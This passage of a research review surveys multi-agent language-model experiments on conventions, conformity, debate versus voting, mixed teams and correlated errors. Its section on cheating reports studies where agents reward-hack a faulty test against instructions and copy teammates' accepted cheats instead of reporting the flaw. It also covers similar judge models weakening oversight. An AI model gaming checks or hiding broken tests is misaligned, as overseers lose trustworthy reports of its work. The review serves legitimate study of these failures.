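Some names won far more often than others, although each should win about equally often over many runs if all are equally good. The clearest case is a version of the game with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is close enough to half to be chance. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The effect varied by model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which could also be chance.

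The bias came from how agents responded to their history. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch, but after two mismatches in a row they favored M. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M about 56 percent of the time. At that rate, two agents match on M about 1.7 times as often as on Q, so more agents have a success with M to repeat, and M's lead grows.

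In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there was none. When the words were "her" and "his", individual agents from four models had nearly the same initial preferences, but groups settled on "her" for two of the models and "his" for the other two. Testing one copy of a model therefore doesn't reveal what a group of copies will choose.

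Outcomes were also more predictable in larger groups. For one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the more successful word in 59.9 percent of runs. This rose to 72.0 percent for groups of ten, 98.1 percent for groups of 100 and practically 100 percent for groups of 1,000. Luck in the first few rounds can decide the result in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias determines the outcome.

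Diversity across runs therefore falls as groups grow. By these figures, two separate groups of three would settle on the same word about 52 percent of the time, and two groups of 100 about 96 percent. An operator who starts several large fleets to get different answers could get the same answer from all of them, even if the fleets never communicate.

### How large a group can agree

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; a version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026), each agent sees the choices of all the others, whereas players of the naming game see only their own partners' choices. Half of the agents start with one meaningless option, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". A program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it what the others currently support, and asks it to choose which option to support. The agents have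 no memory, earn no points and receive no instruction to agree.

Most models tended to choose the more popular option. De Marzo and colleagues describe this tendency with one formula:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, and P(m) is the probability that the next agent chooses the first. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and it differs between models.

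Suppose 60 of 100 agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent chooses at random. If β is 1, it chooses the first option about 60 percent of the time, which roughly maintains the majority. If β is 3, the figure is 77 percent, and the majority grows. Small majorities therefore grow only when β is above 1.

Complete agreement requires a stronger pull. Even in a unanimous group, an agent chooses the other option with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents averages fewer than one dissenter only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of N. That threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

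In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed completely in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, so agreement would take impractically long above a certain group size. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit is unknown because its majority force was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, and the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree was measured in a single run.

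The limit was higher for models that did better on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. All the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. If the trend has continued, a group of current models will rarely be too large to agree on an arbitrary choice.

Large groups had more trouble agreeing here than in the naming game, probably because these agents responded to a list of the whole group, whereas a player of the naming game responds to a few recent partners. Miscounting probably wasn't the cause, since De Marzo and colleagues found no similar decline in simple counting tasks. The groups that failed to agree weren't exploring usefully, because their members were only switching between two meaningless options.

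The structure of the network also affects which conventions survive. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash agents play the naming game on the eight 16-member networks that Mason and Watts had used with people. Over 432 runs, more competing letters survived in networks with tight clusters and long paths. Longer memory made those networks settle sooner, but into several local conventions instead of one. In the other networks, longer memory slowed settling. Clustering thus preserves variety in conventions, as slow networks can preserve variety in solutions, but here the variety is harmful, because a fleet of agents gains nothing when its two halves use different file formats.

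### Poor, fragile and sticky conventions

A convention can be bad for a group in several ways. It may be poor, meaning that another would serve the group better. It may be fragile, so that a few agents can overturn it. Or it may be sticky, so that the group keeps it after circumstances change and another becomes better. A poor convention can persist because it is sticky, but if it is fragile, a few well-informed agents may be able to replace it.

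To test how fragile these conventions were, Ashery and colleagues started with groups whose agents remembered only successful rounds with one letter, then introduced a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention. The stronger letter, M, is the one that groups tended to choose when they started without memories.

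| Model | Group size | To overturn Q, the weaker letter | To overturn M, the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the threshold was 25 percent, but language models have no single threshold. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when two thirds of their members were committed to Q. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports similar differences within one model. In large groups of a DeepSeek model, a 3 percent minority could replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63 percent. A convention may therefore withstand one rival and quickly give way to another.

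The Llama 3 result also shows why long stability is weak evidence that a convention is robust. These groups kept using Q indefinitely when left alone, but one committed agent among 48, about 2 percent, overturned it. That result comes from only three runs, and the agents remembered three rounds instead of five, which probably made the old convention easier to forget.

No convention in these games could be worse than another, because matching on any name earned the same reward. If matching on Q earned more than matching on M, a group that had settled on M could get stuck with the worse convention, as Koçak and colleagues' simulated groups did, because no agent would gain by switching alone.

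Language models might well behave like this. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that their agents' choices fit a simple rule well, which is to predict the partner's choice from recent rounds and pick the best response. That rule would keep a group on M. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) does use a game with unequal conventions, the stag hunt, in which players do best if they all take a risk together but a player who takes it alone does badly. However, it studies whether agents can still coordinate when the information they share is corrupted, not whether they can leave a poor convention.

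The closest test of stickiness is De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They gave groups of 50 agents 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs" or "globalism" and "nationalism", and tested nine models. Because models often favour one side of such a pair, the formula for an agent's choice gains a term h for the model's own preference:

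$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}$$

In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added committed agents, which always supported the side the model did not favour, and later withdrew them. On a question about gender and sex classification, the group of Gemma 3 agents moved to that side when 35 committed agents were added and stayed there after they left. On a question about renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original view after 225 committed agents were added and then withdrawn.

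The formula explains the difference because it gives a group two stable states when its agents follow the majority strongly and have a moderate preference of their own. The group's history determines which state it is in. As the strength of conformity, β, increases, a majority can override stronger preferences. If β is 2, a group can get stuck on the side it does not favour as long as its agents would choose their favoured side less than about 74 percent of the time in an evenly divided group. If β is 3, the limit rises to about 93 percent. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

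This experiment changed the group's members without changing which option was better. A group that settles on an option its model does not prefer is not necessarily wrong, since the preference may be mistaken. But the result shows that a convention can persist after its cause is removed.

### When cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, a clearly harmful practice in which agents get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how their work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, preregistering the design and predictions of each. About 80 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

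Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents from getting around the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents worked either alone or in teams. Each team had a shared record of its members' work, in which an automatic check usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of teammates, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads others to cheat too. Vaid's experiments with planted records are better evidence. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6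 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The 44 percent is surprisingly high for a model that rarely cheated alone. The likely cause is a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so agents could start cheating without an example to copy. When team agents had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated.

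Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers, using a different setting, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the planted honest agents said nothing, the cheating rate rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the rate was 12 percent after three rounds.

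Whether to call this a norm depends on why the agents copied. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a social norm depends on shared expectations, which matching behaviour alone doesn't establish. Vaid found some evidence that approval mattered. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying of the same cheat from 96 to 68 percent. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to have taken both permission to cheat and a working method from the record.

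The cheating persisted within an agent's own session. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 versus 32 percent. Fresh copies of a model can therefore rid a group of a bad habit that came from what earlier agents had read, although they bring no new ideas.

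Dissent worked much better before a cheat had official approval. After an honest teammate warned them, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one that the record showed as accepted.

Text-based measures of diversity could miss this kind of convergence. In the experiment where agents worked alone, each agent that cheated wrote its own code, so their programs could look varied even though the agents had all broken the same rule.

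### What games without right answers can tell us

One objection to the naming game is that every name is equally good, so a group that settles on M has missed nothing better and cannot have converged too early. Agents doing research can see that one method scores higher than another, which gives them a reason to abandon a bad choice. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the study had found only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation and did not show that agents can handle complex joint work.

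The objection is a good reason not to treat 15 population rounds as a forecast of how quickly a research fleet will settle on a method. It is weaker for choices that agents get little feedback on, such as names, file formats and ways of dividing up work. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. The function can pass every correctness test, so the agents may never learn that a faster one exists.

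Feedback also has to be correct. In most of Vaid's team experiments, agents received a verdict on every submission, but the verdicts rewarded cheating and helped it spread. Agents also have to draw the right conclusions from what they see. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents learn from observed outcomes and vote on a norm for the group. Whether a beneficial norm emerges depends partly on the model and on the wording of its instructions.

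None of these experiments made one name more valuable than another and then changed which was better, so they can't show how much better an alternative must be before a group switches. In the opinion experiments, though, a strong preference brought the group back to renewable energy, while a weaker one left a group stuck on the side it didn't favour. If evidence of quality works like a built-in preference, a group may abandon a poor convention when the difference in scores is large but not when it is small. Small differences are also the hardest to detect when scores are noisy, as the *Athanor* agents' scores were.

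## Experiments on debate, voting and mixed teams

On questions with known answers, researchers can check whether a group that lost diversity also lost accuracy. Most of this work is on multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using copies of a single model, and reported gains on arithmetic and reasoning tests.

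A debating group produces several answers and also discusses them, so comparing it with a single agent can't show whether the extra answers or the discussion helped. It is more informative to compare the group with a vote on the answers its agents gave before reading each other's.

### How a correct minority loses or wins

One problem from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, asks how many guests would make two party venues cost the same. The first charges $200, and food costs another $5 per guest. The second charges $25 per guest with food included. The answer is 10, but an agent that leaves out the food cost will divide 200 by 25 and answer 8.

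Suppose two of five agents give the correct answer, 10, and three answer 8. If every agent then adopts the majority's answer, all five say 8. A vote on the first answers would also have chosen 8. But before the discussion, someone who checked both answers could have found the correct one, and afterwards only 8 is left to check.

Whether discussion helps a correct minority depends on whether agents switch to the right answer more often than they abandon it. Suppose one of the two correct agents points out that eight guests would cost $240 at the first venue and $200 at the second. If each of the three mistaken agents has a 50 percent chance of accepting this, and the correct agents don't waver, the probability that at least one switches is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, and one switch is enough to win the vote. If instead each correct agent has a 50 percent chance of giving in, and each mistaken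 agent has only a 20 percent chance of switching, the right answer wins about 18 percent of the time.

### Discussion compared with voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran groups of five copies of one small model on seven tests covering mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
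| One agent alone | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Fewer connections, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Fewer connections, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| A central agent combines the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| A central agent combines the answers, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

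Voting had the highest average for both models, and it takes less computation than debate because each agent answers only once. For Qwen, though, the advantage comes entirely from the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic, voting was correct 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for two rounds of full debate and 67 percent for five. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3 percent and voting 69.1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 75.7 percent alone on GSM8K, 94.3 with voting and 94.0 with two rounds of debate.

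To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent's belief as something like an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball to decide what to say. After each round, it adds a ball for every answer it read. Suppose the urn holds a balls, a share p of them for the right answer, and the agent reads n answers from agents that are also right with probability p. The expected new share is

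$$E[p'] = \frac{ap + np}{a + n} = p$$

This quantity is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Discussion makes some agents more accurate and others less, but it doesn't improve their accuracy on average.

Discussion can make a group less accurate even when its members' average accuracy stays the same. If five independent agents each answer a two-choice question correctly 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68 percent of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer while their average accuracy stays at 60 percent, the group is right only 60 percent of the time. Voting works because different agents make different mistakes, and agreement removes those differences. Copies of one model have correlated errors, so they gain less from voting than independent agents would, but agreement can still remove that smaller gain.

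The proof assumes that agents only count answers. An agent that checks the sum for eight guests doesn't behave like the urn, so the theorem can't rule out that good arguments help. The evidence against that comes from the experiment, where the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. Good and bad persuasion seem to have roughly cancelled out in these models. On arithmetic, the Qwen groups scored below a single agent's 81 percent after five rounds, so discussion there probably did more harm than just erasing the gain from voting.

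Discussion probably helped in an arithmetic test reported in *Hear Both Sides* (2026). Agents running Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, scored 42.0 percent working alone, 63.5 percent after one round of debate and 72.0 percent after two. Voting could account for the first gain but probably not the second, because the second round added no voters. On GSM8K, the second round made no difference.

Choi and colleagues then tested a rule that fixed an agent's answer once it was right. With this rule, five rounds of full debate raised Qwen's average to 82.9 percent, well above the vote. But an operator can't use the rule without already knowing the answers. The rule also exaggerates the benefit of discussion, because wrong agents get another try every round while right ones can't change their answers, so scores would rise even if the agents ignored one another. A version that doesn't require the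 correct answers, in which an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority, scored 76.3 percent after two rounds. That recovers most of the accuracy lost in debate but doesn't beat the vote.

### Giving up a correct answer

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked how individual agents changed their answers. They formed ten three-agent teams from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and gave each team two rounds of debate on three tests. In 21 of the 30 comparisons, the team was less accurate after debate than in a vote beforehand, although many of the differences were small enough to be noise.

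Among the agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no teammate shared it. Lone answers are often wrong, so a lack of agreement is a reason to recheck an answer, but not to abandon it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases they increased.

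After debate, every team did worse on CommonsenseQA, but six of the ten improved on GSM8K. The difference may be that agents can check each other's reasoning on GSM8K's math problems. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and no calculation can decide between options such as "wearing out" and "falling apart". But being able to check does not seem to be enough for debate to help. Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents lost the most on arithmetic, where checking should be easiest, perhaps because agents don't always check arguments even when they can.

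### Who reads whose answers

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, reducing the number of connections between agents made little difference on average. It did help Qwen on arithmetic, where sparsely connected groups scored 79 percent after five rounds and fully connected groups scored 67 percent. The central arrangement did worst on average, probably because one agent's summary replaced five separate answers, so a mistake in the summary reached every agent.

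Agents in a network can give more varied answers on a search task than on a question with only a few possible answers. *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents* (Zomer and De Domenico, 2026) compared language-model agents with simple particles on a search task. The particles come from particle swarm optimization, an older method for finding the best point of a mathematical function. Each particle moves partly towards the best point it has found and partly towards the best point its neighbours have found, with some randomness.

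The language-model agents made better individual decisions than the particles, but groups of them tended to converge too early. Zomer and De Domenico attribute this to the agents' tendency to agree and their skill at exploiting patterns. Changing the network reduced the problem, but the groups then usually converged more slowly than the particles. De Domenico adds in the newsletter *Complexity Thoughts* that groups found the best solution more reliably than isolated agents, but only when communication preserved enough diversity.

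Lazer and Friedman's simulation would predict this for agents that quickly copy a leader. There is little other evidence of this kind for language models. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that put groups of language models on different networks for a step-by-step spatial search. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that agents imitate one another imperfectly and with a delay, which slows convergence but can distort information as it spreads.

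### Copies of one model or several models

An obvious way to make a team less uniform is to use different models. The table shows results, in percent, for four of Wynn and colleagues' teams on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Team of three | MMLU, vote | MMLU, after debate | GSM8K, vote | GSM8K, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 81.4 | 82.2 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
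| Three Llama | 61.6 | 57.8 | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 51.8 | 43.6 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| One of each | 57.8 | 63.4 | 86.8 | 90.2 |

Replacing one Llama agent with Mistral, the weakest model, lowered the MMLU score by about 10 points before debate and 14 after. The team with one Llama, one Mistral and one GPT-4o mini agent improved after debate on both tests, so mixed teams can benefit from debate. But GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6 on MMLU and 93.2 on GSM8K. On MMLU, debate only partly made up for letting the two weaker models outvote GPT-4o mini.

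In the most favourable case, a team of one GPT-4o mini agent and two copies of a weaker model scored 92.8 percent on GSM8K after debate. This was almost as high as the score for three copies of GPT-4o mini, but no better than asking GPT-4o mini once. With two copies of the other weaker model instead, the team scored 87.8 percent.

The models in these teams differ in ability as well as in approach, so the teams are a poor test of the effect of diversity alone. A fairer test would combine different models of about equal ability.

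Some researchers vary the instructions instead. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) counts a team as heterogeneous if its agents' instructions define distinct personas or expertise, even if every agent runs the same model. Such roles may change the reasoning very little. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B different roles and 100 GSM8K questions. The average cosine similarity between their written reasoning was 0.888. By the Vendi score, three texts that similar count as about 1.4 distinct items. Some of the similarity is unavoidable, because correct solutions to one problem share numbers and steps.

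Choi and colleagues got mixed results when they gave agents different roles. On GSM8K, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3 percent after two rounds of full debate, compared with 93.7 percent for a vote. On medical questions, a team with a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2 percent after debate, slightly better than the 82.4 percent it scored by voting.

The best evidence about differences between models comes from Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They tested all 276 pairings of 23 open models, including each model with itself. To measure similarity, they fed the same texts to both models, recorded each model's internal activity, and calculated how closely the two matched in which texts produced similar activity. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the pairs ranged from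 0.11 to 0.92.

Pairs of similar models cooperated better. In one game, a model picked a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner had to guess the word. The most similar pairs were predicted to make about 66 percent more correct guesses than the least similar ones. In creative tasks, where each model brainstormed, read both sets of ideas and wrote its own piece, similar pairs produced fewer distinct results. The effect was largest for haiku, where the most similar pairs produced roughly three fewer distinct poems out of ten than the least similar ones. Writing quality, as rated by another model, didn't change with similarity.

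Similar partners therefore understand each other better but produce a narrower range of output. The link was strongest when similarity was measured in the models' early layers, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that shared word meanings matter most. The link held after controlling for model size, general ability and maker, but the study compared existing models, which may differ in other ways. The creative tasks also had no right answers, so the results don't show that dissimilar pairs solve problems better.

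Whether two models come from the same maker does not reliably predict how similar they are. Models from one family were usually more alike, but the least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that family matters less than the later training that teaches a model how to respond. Taking one model from each company, as earlier studies recommended, may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

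Mixed teams can also lose diversity as they talk. Kong and colleagues put models from different families into one open-ended conversation, and mixing them did not reliably increase diversity. A single model that kept reading its own output lost diversity in a similar way, so conformity can't be the only cause. Potter and colleagues' pairs shared their ideas once, whereas these conversations ran for 200 rounds and had no task. A mixed team might start with more ideas but lose them if it talks long enough without new information.

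### When one agent is enough

Most debate experiments give the group more computing than the single agent. But Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, held the budget, instructions and tools fixed across 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. If a single agent performed above a certain level, adding agents was unlikely to help. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 percent of new cases from two tests of programming and command-line work. The researchers present it as a practical rule and don't claim that it holds everywhere. Their full statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance.

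In an earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a single agent took 7.2 turns on average. Agents that talked directly to one another took 26.1, a team with a coordinator took 27.7, and a team with both took 44.3. All of them had about 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning, so the single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn and the team with both about 110. When one agent already answers most questions correctly, the others have few mistakes to fix, and the conversation uses tokens that the agent could have used for its own reasoning.

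*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports results more favourable to teams. It arranges agents in a network without loops and reports that performance follows an S-shaped curve as the number of agents grows, rising quickly in the middle and then levelling off. The two findings are compatible, because adding agents also increases the total computation unless the operator fixes it.

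### Disagreement inside one model

A single agent may do well partly because it argues with itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions and changed approach far more often, even in outputs of equal length. On one chemistry problem, an AI judge found five distinct perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical checker. An ordinary model from the same company reasoned from a single perspective and got the answer wrong.

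Counting the voices in a text requires interpretation, so experiments that intervene on the model are more convincing. Kim, Lai and colleagues found a feature inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that is active when the model writes expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened this feature while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and the model changed perspective more often. It also checked its results much more often, so the experiment doesn't establish that disagreement caused the gain.

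In one training experiment, researchers first trained small models on solutions to the same problems, written either as a dialogue between several characters or as a monologue. They then trained the models further by rewarding them, mainly for correct answers. After 40 steps of this reward training, a Qwen model that had started with dialogues was right about 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for one that had started with monologues. With a Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. However, a Qwen model that skipped the first stage eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one and developed similar conversational habits as it did.

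If one model can stage its own debate, an operator gets some of the benefit without any messages between agents. But all sides of that debate draw on the same training, so they are likely to share the same false beliefs. Varied reasoning within each agent also doesn't make the group diverse. A hundred copies may hold much the same internal debate and reach the same conclusion, as the overlapping tests of Zheng and colleagues' agents suggest.

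## Similarity between models: theory and measurements

Agents that never exchange a message can still agree, often because they are right. Agreement on a wrong answer, or on one of many acceptable answers, needs another explanation. The agents may be copies of one model, as in *Athanor*. They may also be different models that learned the same misconceptions from much the same training text, or that learned how to respond through similar post-training. Preventing agents from communicating removes none of these causes.

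### How many independent judgments a group contains

Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

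| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The effective number of independent judgments never exceeds 1/r, however many agents join. At r = 0.5, going from 5 agents to 100 adds about a third of a judgment. Lowering r to 0.1 makes the 100 agents equivalent to about nine independent ones.

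Correlation weakens checking in the same way. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses are independent, 1 percent of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 5.5 percent do.

The formula applies to averages, and correlation does less damage when a search keeps only its best result. If scores follow a normal distribution and r is 0.5, the best of 100 agents is about as good as the best of 16 independent ones, rather than the two that the formula gives. This assumes that every agent has some chance of finding the good idea. If the model can't produce the idea, more copies won't help.

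### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
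| Expected if they picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

More accurate models were more alike. On Helm, the estimates of Kim and colleagues imply that when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they give the same wrong answer about 74 percent of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points on Helm and about 7 on Hugging Face. Potter and colleagues also found that a model's maker is a poor guide to similarity.

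Some of this similarity may have causes other than shared misconceptions. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may choose those. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models look alike, because they would all be marked wrong for giving the true answer.

These agreement rates are not values of r, so they can't go into the formula above. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, but not how often they fail on the same questions. Both matter when an operator treats agreement as confirmation. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of four-choice questions correctly. If their errors are independent, about 6 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their successes have a correlation of 0.5 and they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of joint failures, about 16 percent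 of the answers they agree on are wrong.

The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Weak models can lower the accuracy of a vote, but correlated errors probably explain much of the shortfall. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 95 percent of the time even if each model were right only 70 percent of the time.

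At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but that inference is weak. If each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

Companies and researchers often use one language model to score the answers of another. If the judge shares a model's misconceptions, it will accept that model's mistakes. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a similarity score that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just because both are right:

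$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the models give to each answer, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and 1 is the maximum.

Nine judge models marked the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Better models are also more similar to good judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although on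 the multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

Differences between models also helped in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, probably because the weaker model had some knowledge the stronger one lacked.

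Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and again found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These findings are correlations across existing models. Nobody has yet shown that making a model less like its judge, without changing its ability, lowers the score the judge gives it.

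### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues conclude that combining models may not bring real variety if their training overlaps.

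The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would look similar by that standard. They found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of answer pairs in the original study, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore more alike than answers expressing different ideas would be, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

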